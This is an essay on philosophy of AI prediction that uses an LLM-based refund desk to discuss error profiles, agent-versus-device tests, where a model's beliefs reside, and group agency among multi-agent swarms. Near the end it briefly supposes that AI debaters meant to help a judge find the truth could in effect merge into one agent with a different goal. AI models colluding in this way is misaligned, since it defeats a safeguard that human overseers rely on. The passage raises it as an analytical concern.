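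The auction rules make this bad pairing unlikely. A buyer with a value of 10 draws bids from a wider range than a buyer with a value of 4, so its bids are higher on average. Only the highest bid and the lowest asking price count at any moment, so the buyers with the highest values tend to trade first, with the sellers who have the lowest costs. In the original simulations, each trade cancelled all other offers, and the programs then drew new prices. The high efficiency also depends on this rule.

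Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that the traders are not as mindless as their name suggests. Programs that bid at random achieved efficient results only when they were barred from trading at a loss. Gode and Sunder regarded this ban as a rule of the market. Gjerstad and Shachat answer that it is really a minimal form of rational behaviour, because no market could enforce it without knowing what each good is worth to each buyer. Tubaro likewise concludes that the traders have more than zero intelligence, and Sunder himself writes that they have the judgement to avoid losses.

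Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute the claim about prices. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with the random traders, 1.70 with people, and 1.74 with a program that estimates from past offers whether its next one will succeed. The random traders therefore account for the market's efficiency but not for its stable prices.

The objection about losses matters less for prediction than for economics, because the ban is a line in the simulation that anyone can read. An engineer can write a similar ban when her code has access to the relevant facts. The refund desk's code has the price of the lamp, so it can forbid a larger refund. It can't check whether the claim is valid, just as a market organiser doesn't know a buyer's private value, so that judgement is left to the models.

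The experiment also suggests testing a prediction by replacing the component with a random choice and checking whether the prediction still holds. The prediction that the market is efficient still holds, but the prediction about Dennett's mathematician in the Skinner box does not, because someone pressing the two buttons at random would choose "35" only half the time. At the refund desk, the 100-euro limit would still hold, but the predicted share of valid claims paid would not, because a random router and a random checker would send many valid claims to staff.

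Rules of this kind help predict totals and rates, such as 99% efficiency, but are little help in predicting which trader will buy next or at what price. They also work best when they can correct or outweigh individual choices, but the refund desk handles each claim separately, so a bad verdict on one claim doesn't improve the next.

### When does a new claim resemble a tested one?

Error profiles seem to help the engineer most, because they describe the judgements she can't put into code. But a profile covers a new message only if that message resembles the tested ones. Suppose she has tested the checker on hundreds of messages about missing parcels. If a customer writes "I'm still waiting for it", she will apply the figures from those tests. She won't apply them to "I'm still waiting for an apology", although most of the words are the same.

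She sorts the messages by meaning and expects the checker to respond to their meaning too. A defender of the argument from ascription can say that the error profile therefore contains an implicit ascription. On this view, she treats the checker as something that understands customers and then counts the times it fails to understand them.

A program can sort the claims instead. It could compare embeddings or rate each claim on a few scales, such as how many of the policy's conditions apply and how much the customer's account differs from the order record. The engineer would train a predictor on these ratings and past verdicts. She then needs to assume only that the checker's error rate is similar for claims with similar ratings, which could be true even if the checker understands nothing.

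She can also test it, for example by leaving every claim about broken glass out of the training data and seeing how well the predictor does on them. Leaving out a random tenth of all claims, as in FLORA-Bench, would be too easy a test.

The defender might reply that somebody still has to understand the messages. GPT-4o reads the questions in ADeLe, and nobody can explain how it recognises that one of them is about false beliefs. In Dennett's terms, this is another loan of intelligence. But the engineer is assuming intelligence in the measuring instrument, which doesn't commit her to any view about the component whose errors she wants to predict. She doesn't have to trust the instrument blindly either, because bad ratings would lead to bad predictions. So the premise that she can predict a new output *only* by asking what would be reasonable is false for a large class of new cases.

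The reply has limits, because the predictor that Zhou and colleagues built from the ratings was less accurate on new tasks and test sets. Programs that predict whether whole workflows will succeed lost far more accuracy when the subject changed. Zhou and colleagues expect training questions with a wider range of demands to close most of the gap. Until someone shows this, the engineer should trust a profile less the further a claim is from what she has tested.

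Similarity of meaning may also be the wrong basis for predicting a model's output. Changing the label on a statement, or adding an irrelevant name to a prompt, can change the output while leaving the task the same. A predictor based only on meaning will miss such effects, and so will a person who imagines how a sensible clerk would respond. The engineer can at least improve the predictor by adding the label to its input.

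Ascribing beliefs may still work better in some new cases. Smolin and Wilder used a model's inferred degree of belief to predict its answers to a new form of question, even on a new subject. A profile built from the old forms would not include the payoffs that mattered in the new form. To choose between the two methods, the engineer would have to compare their predictions for the same component.

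### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, developed a formal comparison of this kind. They call a description of a system a *device* if it directly maps inputs to outputs, and an *agent* if it specifies a goal and predicts actions that serve it. The two start with equal probability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, then gives

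```
P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)
```

Here `G` is the probability that the agent description gave to the observed behaviour, averaged over many possible goals, and `D` is the probability that the device description gave to it, averaged over many possible rules. The paper leaves out the design stance, according to a footnote, but its devices still resemble error profiles because they predict outputs from observed patterns without reference to physics.

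The researchers tested the idea on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent description, the triangle heads for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The device description predicts each move from the last move and whatever is directly in front of the triangle. The test strongly favoured the device description when the triangle ran in circles. It favoured the agent description by almost 1,000 to 1 when the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. It also favoured the agent description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, so the test doesn't require perfect rationality.

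The test compares descriptions only with each other, so the result depends on which ones are included, and the winner may still predict poorly. In one run, the triangle first headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. An agent description with a fixed goal predicted this path far worse than the device description did, but one that allowed the goal to change predicted it far better. In another run, the triangle made 100 random moves, and the test gave a probability of 0.92 that it was a device, but assigning each of the four directions a probability of 1/4 would have predicted those moves better than either description.

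To apply the test to the refund desk's checker, suppose the device description is that it rejects any claim in which the customer suggests an amount and approves the rest. The agent description is that it aims to apply the refund policy. Both allow for exceptions 10% of the time. The engineer looks at 50 claims in the log. On 40 of them the two descriptions predict the same verdict, so these don't help her choose. On the other ten, the verdict matched the agent description seven times and the device description three times. Each of these ten verdicts multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9 in favour of the description it matches, so the final odds are 9⁷/9³ = 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1 in favour of the agent description.

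The device descriptions in the grid world also have a version of the resemblance problem, because they learn a separate set of probabilities for each situation. With two possible verdicts, their formula would give a probability of `(a + 1) / (n + 2)` for approval after `a` approvals in `n` similar cases. After eight approvals in eight cases, this is 0.9. In a new situation it is 1/2, which favors neither verdict, while the agent description still gives a definite answer. The device description can do better only if it has a way to treat new situations as similar to old ones, which ratings like those in ADeLe would provide.

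The test could even help with the lamp, where it was unclear whether to imagine a clerk who only applies the policy or one who also wants to keep customers. Orseau and colleagues compared four goals, one for each balloon, and the engineer could compare these two clerks in the same way. Suppose the log contains five claims on which the clerks would act differently, and the drafter acted like the strict clerk on four of them. With the same 10% allowance for exceptions, the odds are 9³, or 729 to 1, in favour of the strict clerk. The engineer should then expect, with a probability of about 0.9, that the drafter will propose nothing for the lamp. She would be ascribing a goal to the drafter, but only because that description had predicted the log better than the other one. A device description might predict the drafter's actions on the same claims better still if she later gave it ratings of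 those claims.

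## What the beliefs would belong to: the model, the role or the whole system

The engineer chose between the strict clerk and the one who wants to keep customers by ascribing a goal to the drafter. But "the drafter" could mean several things. Suppose the shop uses a single model as router, drafter and checker, and only the prompts differ. She then predicts that the checker will reject the lamp claim because it believes that the lamp arrived intact. Does this belief belong to the model's weights, to the weights together with the checker's prompt, or to the whole desk?

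The answer affects her predictions because it determines which outputs count as evidence. Suppose the logs show that the drafter proposes a full refund whenever a courier has left a parcel with a neighbour. If the weights contain the belief that such a parcel never arrived, the checker should share that belief and approve the refund. If the belief belongs to the drafter's role, the drafter's record is weak evidence of what the checker will do.

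| What has the belief | What the engineer can learn it from | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | outputs in any role, even at other shops | a new model |
| The prompted role | the checker's own verdicts | a new model or a new prompt |
| The whole desk | payments and refusals | a new model, new prompts or new code |

### Beliefs in the weights

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) divide the question of whether language models have beliefs and desires into two parts: whether the models have internal states that represent the world, and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They consider the evidence for representations strong. In one of their main examples, Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves in Othello, a board game with 64 squares, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained a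 *probe*, a separate program that receives only the model's activations, to guess whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong 1.7% of the time.

*Representationalists* hold that a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal role in the system. *Interpretivists*, including Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs if ascribing beliefs and desires to it is the best way to explain its behaviour, whatever is inside it. On both views, beliefs normally have to guide action together with desires, so a representation alone does not amount to a belief.

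It is hard to attribute beliefs to the weights alone, because they do nothing on their own. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) points out that a language model, strictly speaking, only returns probabilities for the next token. He accepts that we can speak of the knowledge encoded in it, but finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of something completely passive. In his view, the word "belief" becomes more appropriate as engineers build the model into systems that do more.

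Knowledge in the weights helps to predict the checker. If the model recognises "I'm still waiting for it" as a report of a missing parcel, or misreads a courier's abbreviation, it will probably do so in all three roles. But the weights can't contain a belief about this particular lamp, which broke after training ended. The same weights would output "reject" with the checker's prompt and "refund claim" with the router's. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise suggest that questions about representation concern the models first, while questions about action concern the chatbots that companies build from them.

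### Beliefs in the role

The evidence about action is less clear. Goldstein and Levinstein find it striking that programming agents now break a large goal into smaller ones, test their code and try again when a plan fails. But these agents get their goals from a user's prompt and typically start each session without memories. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to ascribing beliefs and desires. If a slight change in wording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see its outputs as steps toward one goal.

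They suggest two possible replies. Perhaps each session produces a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or perhaps all the outputs serve a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe.

These replies lead to different predictions at the refund desk. If each session is a separate agent, the engineer should look for the checker's goal in its prompt and expect the drafter to have a different one. If both sessions act on the model's wish to please, they should make mistakes in the same direction. She could test this by adding "this refund would mean so much to me" to a hundred messages and seeing whether the drafter's proposals and the checker's verdicts both become more generous. Even then, she would have to work out whether the model was trying to please the customer or the shop.

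Roles can also affect each other if they share a conversation. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments in which an early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had previously played the responder. The refund desk's code prevents this, because each call starts a new conversation.

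Shanahan also describes chatbots as role players. The prompt describes a character, and the model writes what that character would plausibly say. In *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, Shanahan (2024) asks whether it could ever make sense to call such systems conscious, given that what they do can be seen as "merely" role play. An engineer who accepts this account can still ask what a careful reviewer would do with the lamp claim, but the goals she ascribes belong to the reviewer in the prompt. If she rewrites the prompt to describe an impatient reviewer, she should expect hasty rejections, even though the weights have not changed.

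In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers sets aside whether such beliefs are real and describes the systems people talk to as quasi-agents with *quasi-beliefs* and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes a claim if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes the claim. Interpretivists give the same account of belief itself, but Chalmers uses it only to define quasi-belief. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a quasi-belief is an actual belief. The engineer can leave that question open because her prediction about the lamp is the same either way.

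Chalmers attributes the quasi-beliefs to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. At the refund desk, each claim would then have its own checker, which exists for a single verdict. The engineer could learn about today's checkers from yesterday's verdicts only because all the checkers come from the same weights and prompt, just as she can learn about one resistor by testing another from the same factory.

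### Characters and players

Can something so short-lived have beliefs at all? The philosopher Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that the companion people seem to meet in a chatbot is an illusion, partly because each step of the conversation may run on a different copy of the model in a different data centre. Keeling and Street reply in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) that two running copies of one model have identical dispositions, so switching between them need not break continuity.

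Keeling and Street also argue that the character is a pattern in the conversation, not something inside any copy. On Dennett's view, a pattern is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every detail. In the Game of Life, for example, a shape called a glider travels across a grid, although each cell only switches on or off. Keeling and Street think that attributing beliefs and desires to the character similarly lets us predict a conversation that would be far too complex to predict from the underlying computations.

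Keeling and Street don't, however, attribute a mind to every character whose behavior we can predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. In their example, Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons & Dragons. Roberta's character, the Ruthless Queen, snaps at Callum's character, Cadenza the Bard, whenever he speaks out of turn. We can predict much of the game by ascribing beliefs and desires to the Queen. But an explanation with only the two players' minds is simpler and more robust than one with four minds, so the Queen has no mind of her own. Keeling and Street argue that no such simpler explanation works for conversations with chatbots.

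The refund desk could likewise be described as three characters or as one player with three parts. A description of the player would be useful if it predicted things that the roles don't, such as mistakes that the drafter and the checker share. The roles clearly matter too, since the team that Yang and colleagues studied turned into three solvers when the researchers removed the role instructions. The engineer therefore has reason to keep records on both the player and the roles. Keeling and Street's case for characters also fits the checker less well than it fits a chatbot, because it relies on a user and a model predicting each other over a conversation, while the checker outputs one word and never gets a reply.

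### Tests of belief and of stable goals

A probe might find a belief if the weights contained one, but Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that probing would be enough. Researchers who look for beliefs inside a model usually check a candidate state against a list of conditions. One list requires the state to be accurate, to fit with the model's other beliefs, to occur across different subjects and to guide the output.

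Friedman and Duede object that *acceptances* could meet these conditions too. To accept something, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as true when deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. A cautious traveller who doesn't believe the train to the airport will be late might still accept that it will, and leave an hour early. Acceptances vary with what is at stake, while beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across situations, so researchers have to vary the situation and observe what the system does to tell them apart. Probes can also be less general than they first appear. One that seemed to distinguish true statements from false ones failed when other researchers tested it on negated sentences, although later probes did better.

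The engineer can run a behavioural test without inspecting the model's internals. She could take 100 claims, change the price of the item from 8 euros to 80, and ask the checker at both prices whether the parcel arrived. The price is almost no evidence about that, but if the answers change with it, she needs separate error rates for cheap and expensive items. She could then ask the same question with the router's and the drafter's prompts. Answers that stay the same across all three prompts are evidence about the weights, and answers that change are evidence about the role. Because the extra question alters the prompt, she should also check that the answers agree with the checker's verdicts in normal use.

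Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, doubt that systems built from language models keep coherent goals. They argue that we can treat something as an agent only if we can tell it apart from its surroundings, it remains the same agent within and between sessions, and it doesn't contradict itself. Language models have difficulty meeting these conditions because they store nothing between calls, produce random outputs, react to small changes in wording and receive everything as text. Perrier and Bennett base their argument on how the models work, and they call for measuring these properties before, during and after deployment. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) gives a practical reason to do so, which is that users don't want a programming agent to assume another identity halfway through a task.

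The checker's lack of memory makes it easier to predict. Unlike a human clerk, it can't become impatient with customers or gradually lose sight of its goal, so it starts the thousandth claim of the day in the same state as the first. Sensitivity to wording makes prediction harder, since it makes both beliefs and error rates less stable. The doubts about goals matter most for systems like Anthropic's research system, whose lead agent works for many steps. An engineer who predicts the agent's last step from the goal in its first prompt has to assume that it still has that goal.

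### Beliefs that an engineer can read

Some systems make up for the missing memory by storing text. In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini count the stored sentences as the system's beliefs, desires and plans, so an engineer could read them. Friedman and Duede summarise the pair's conditions for a stored state to count as a desire. It must have content that the world can match or fail to match, it must have causal effects, and common-sense generalisations about desire must be largely true of it. In particular, the system should tend to act in ways that would, if its beliefs were true, bring about what the stored sentence describes. Programming agents often seem to meet these conditions, because they write a list of steps and then follow it.

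However, storing a sentence doesn't guarantee that it has any effect. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that stored text can influence the next action only if it is among the tokens the model is processing. Its example is an assistant that is supposed to care about privacy. Whenever the context contains nothing about privacy, this part of the assistant's identity is inactive, even if a file describes it. An engineer who reads the stored sentences therefore also has to read the code that selects which of them the model receives.

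A sentence can be in the context without having any effect, as when ChatDev was told not to use a fixed list of words. The engineer can test whether a sentence has an effect by editing it. She could change "check the supplier's figures" to "ignore the supplier's figures" in a stored plan and run the next step 20 times with each version. If the model does the same thing with both, the sentence isn't guiding it, even if it looks like an intention.

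Reading the stored text also can't reveal what the model never wrote down. If a research agent treats all prices as including tax, this assumption may affect every figure in its report without appearing in its notes. The notes are accurate but incomplete, and the engineer may learn of the assumption only when she finds the wrong figures.

A stored plan is the clearest example of a state that belongs to the system as a whole. If an engineer replaces the model halfway through a task, the new model can read the plan and continue with it, so the plan doesn't belong to either model's weights. If several components read the plan, it doesn't belong to a single role either.

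### Beliefs of the whole swarm

Philosophers were discussing whether companies and committees have beliefs of their own long before there were swarms. *Two theories of group agency* (Strohmaier, 2019) describes the two main positions. *Interpretivists* hold that a group has beliefs and goals if an ideal observer could predict its behaviour by ascribing them. Deborah Tollefsen takes this view in *Groups as Agents* (2015), as do Christian List and Philip Pettit in *Group Agency* (2011). *Functionalists* think that the group must also have internal states with the right causes and effects. For instance, evidence of rain leads to a belief that it is raining, and that belief, combined with a wish to stay dry, leads to carrying an umbrella.

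In one of Tollefsen's examples, we can predict how the Ford Motor Company will respond to a rise in petrol prices while ignoring what individual managers do. A customer can likewise treat the refund desk as something that knows the shop's policy and wants to refund valid claims. This correctly predicts what the desk will do about most parcels that never arrived, but it gives the wrong prediction for the 140-euro coffee machine unless the customer also treats the desk as wanting to leave large payments to staff.

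Critics object that interpretivism counts too many things as agents. We could roughly predict some of humanity's behaviour by assuming it intends to warm the planet, but humanity has no such intention. List and Pettit therefore require a group's attitudes to be coherent and track the facts, and its actions to follow from those attitudes. Humanity fails this test because it also closes coal plants. The refund desk might fail it too, if it pays one claim and refuses an identical one the next day.

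Corver (2025), in *Explaining collective agency*, defends interpretivism about groups but thinks the observer has to look inside them. He thinks the main evidence for what a group believes and wants should be the beliefs and intentions of the members who take part in its internal processes. When the checker rejects the drafter's proposal to pay 30 euros for the lamp, an outsider sees only that the desk doesn't pay. An engineer who has seen the disagreement in the log would be less confident that the desk will refuse the next claim of this kind.

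But if it is uncertain whether the checker has beliefs, anything we infer about the desk from those beliefs is uncertain too. The same beliefs among the members can also lead the desk to different decisions. Suppose the desk uses three checkers, and the policy grants a refund if the item arrived damaged and the customer reported it within 14 days.

| | Arrived damaged? | Reported in time? | Refund due? |
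|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | yes | yes | yes |
| Checker B | yes | no | no |
| Checker C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The desk pays the refund if the code counts votes on each condition, but refuses if it counts votes on the refund itself. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The checkers' beliefs are the same in both cases, so the engineer also has to read the code that counts the votes to know what the desk will do, or what it "believes" about the refund.

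### Two groups with the same members

Strohmaier argues that even an ideal observer can't determine what a group intends from its outward behaviour. In his example, a university department chooses committee members by lot, and its teaching and public engagement committees happen to have the same members. Each committee can dissolve itself or the other just by intending to. At a joint meeting, the members agree to flip a coin. If it lands heads, each committee will intend to dissolve itself, and if it lands tails, each will intend to dissolve the other. Whichever way the coin lands, both committees immediately cease to exist.

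Both outcomes look the same from outside. Because the coin toss settled the matter, the committees' earlier dispositions don't show which intentions they formed, and afterward the committees no longer exist to show it. But everyone at the meeting knows how the coin landed. Strohmaier concludes that the intentions depend on what happened inside the groups, as functionalists hold.

An interpretivist could reply that there was only one group, but Strohmaier points out that the two committees had different duties. If the interpretivist says there is no fact about who intended what, the members will disagree, because they saw the decision being made. Denying that the committees had any intentions would mean denying that ordinary, rational groups have them. The interpretivist could also count the discussion at the meeting as part of the groups' behaviour. Strohmaier thinks this would remove any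 interesting difference between interpretivism and functionalism, much as Dennett would if he counted the activity of neurons as a person's behaviour.

We can rebuild the case with two swarms. Suppose a refund desk and an exchange desk use the same weights and the same three prompts, and the code lets each desk shut down itself or the other. In a joint run, a random number determines whether each desk's recorded decision is to shut down itself or the other. Both desks stop either way, and customers can't tell the difference. The log contains the number, so the engineer can look it up. If someone deletes the log, no member remembers the joint run, because the models store nothing.

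In the software version, whether two swarms have the same members also depends on what counts as a member. If the members are the weights, every swarm that uses only this model has the same single member, whether it handles refunds or plays chess. If the members are prompted roles, two swarms have the same members only when both their models and their prompts match.

Strohmaier built his final case so that the two possibilities have the same visible result, so which one is true makes no difference to a prediction. It does make a difference in one of his simpler cases, where one of the committees sends everybody an unsigned invitation to the pub from an account that doesn't identify it. Similarly, if a customer gets a strange email from an address that both swarms use, the engineer has to look inside the swarms to find out which one sent it and is therefore more likely to send another.

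### A causal test for collective agents

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives the interpretivist idea a mathematical form. Under its definition, a group is a collective agent if a model that treats it as a single rational decision-maker correctly predicts its joint behaviour, including when someone intervenes in the system.

They start with a detailed model of all the members and a simple model in which the group is one decision-maker. In the simple model, the group has a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome, and it chooses whatever gives the highest expected number. Two translations connect the models. One, called τ, turns detailed outcomes into simple ones. The other, called ω, turns an intervention on the members into an intervention on the group. The simple model is a valid *abstraction* of the detailed one if this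 holds for every intervention `y` that ω can translate:

```
probabilities of τ(outcomes) in the detailed model after y
    = probabilities of outcomes in the simple model after ω(y)
```

We get the same answer whether we intervene on the members and then summarise the result, or translate the intervention into the simple model's terms and use that model to predict the result.

Jørgensen and colleagues' main example is the *actor-critic* design, common in machine learning. The actor aims to choose actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic aims to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, so neither has the reward itself as its goal. They prove that, in a one-step version, an agent that maximises the reward is a valid abstraction of the pair. If someone changes which actions lead to rewards, the critic's ratings change, and the actor's choices change as a result.

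A definition like this could easily cover every system, because any system counts as rational if its utility function gives every outcome the same number. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if it changes its policy (its rule for turning observations into actions) when something else in the system works differently. They prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if its members' policies stay fixed however the rest of the system works and the simple model keeps every distinction in what the group observes.

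The refund desk seems to meet both conditions. Suppose a faulty update makes the payment service pay when the code tells it not to, and withhold payment when the code tells it to pay. An agent whose goal was to pay valid claims would swap its verdicts. The desk would keep giving the same verdicts, because its weights and prompts are fixed and no component receives information about the fault. A customer might still predict the desk's everyday decisions very well by ascribing that goal to it, so the causal test is stricter than a test of prediction alone. The desk together with its engineer might pass the causal test, since she would notice the wrong payments and change the code.

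The proof doesn't exclude every swarm with fixed weights. Some systems check the results of their actions and try something else if those actions failed. If the simple model leaves out the messages through which such a system detects the failure, the second condition no longer holds, and the system might count as a non-trivial agent. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying their framework to debates in which two models argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Debate could fail as a safeguard if the two debaters in effect formed one agent with a different goal.

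They also tested the idea in a simulation in which five countries with 1,000 citizens in total decide how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world's total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and predicted each country's new level of pollution by treating the country as one agent. A neural network learned the translation ω from 1,000 such changes, and they tested it on 500 others. The baseline for comparison always predicted the levels from before the change. The table gives the average errors, added up over the five countries.

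| How each country decides | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| It chooses the level with the highest total utility, and payments encourage honest answers (the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule) | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| It takes the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under the first rule, the citizens' total utility has the form that the researchers assumed for a country, so the agent model is exact and the small error comes from the learned translation. The agent model isn't guaranteed to be exact for the median vote, but it still predicted the result well. With a randomly chosen citizen, treating countries as agents gave worse predictions than assuming that nothing had changed. Part of this large error comes from the random choice, which no single predicted number could capture.

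### From readability to agency and back

A swarm may be an agent even if we can read its design. In the simulation, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule fits on one line and the researchers knew every citizen's preferences, yet treating each country as an agent correctly described its behaviour. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) make the more general point that beliefs, desires and intentions may be useful for explaining and predicting behaviour even when we can also explain it in another way.

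A thought experiment by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, which Strohmaier discusses, does not support the argument that readable systems can't be agents. Peacocke imagines a human body without a brain, which a computer on Mars moves by radio. We could predict the body as well as any person by ascribing beliefs to it, but once we know how it works, it seems wrong to say that it has any. We change our minds because something on Mars controls the body, and we would do so even if the computer's program were completely unreadable.

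The argument is stronger under a stricter definition, on which something is an agent only if we can predict it better by ascribing beliefs and goals to it than by any other method. A system would then not be an agent if we could predict it equally well from its design, but being able to read the refund desk's code doesn't let us predict whether it will refund the lamp. The stricter definition also makes agency depend on who or what is predicting. A chess computer would be an agent for its human opponent but not for a machine fast enough to trace its program.

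A swarm isn't necessarily an agent just because its design doesn't predict what it will do. Ascribing beliefs and goals to a system can fail where the design stance also fails. For example, asking what a cryptographic hash function wants doesn't help predict its output, and asking how a reasonable test-taker would respond to an irrelevant name in the prompt doesn't help predict a language model's answer.

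Examples of all four combinations exist:

| | Ascribing beliefs and goals predicts it | Ascribing beliefs and goals doesn't predict it |
|---|---|---|
| **Its design predicts it** | a country that uses the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule | the totals of two dice over many throws |
| **Its design doesn't predict it in practice** | a chess computer in 1971 | a cryptographic hash function |

So neither argument is valid. To find out whether a swarm is an agent in the interpretivist's sense, someone has to ascribe beliefs and goals to it, predict what it will do in new cases and count how often the predictions are right. A functionalist would also want to know which internal states produced the behaviour.
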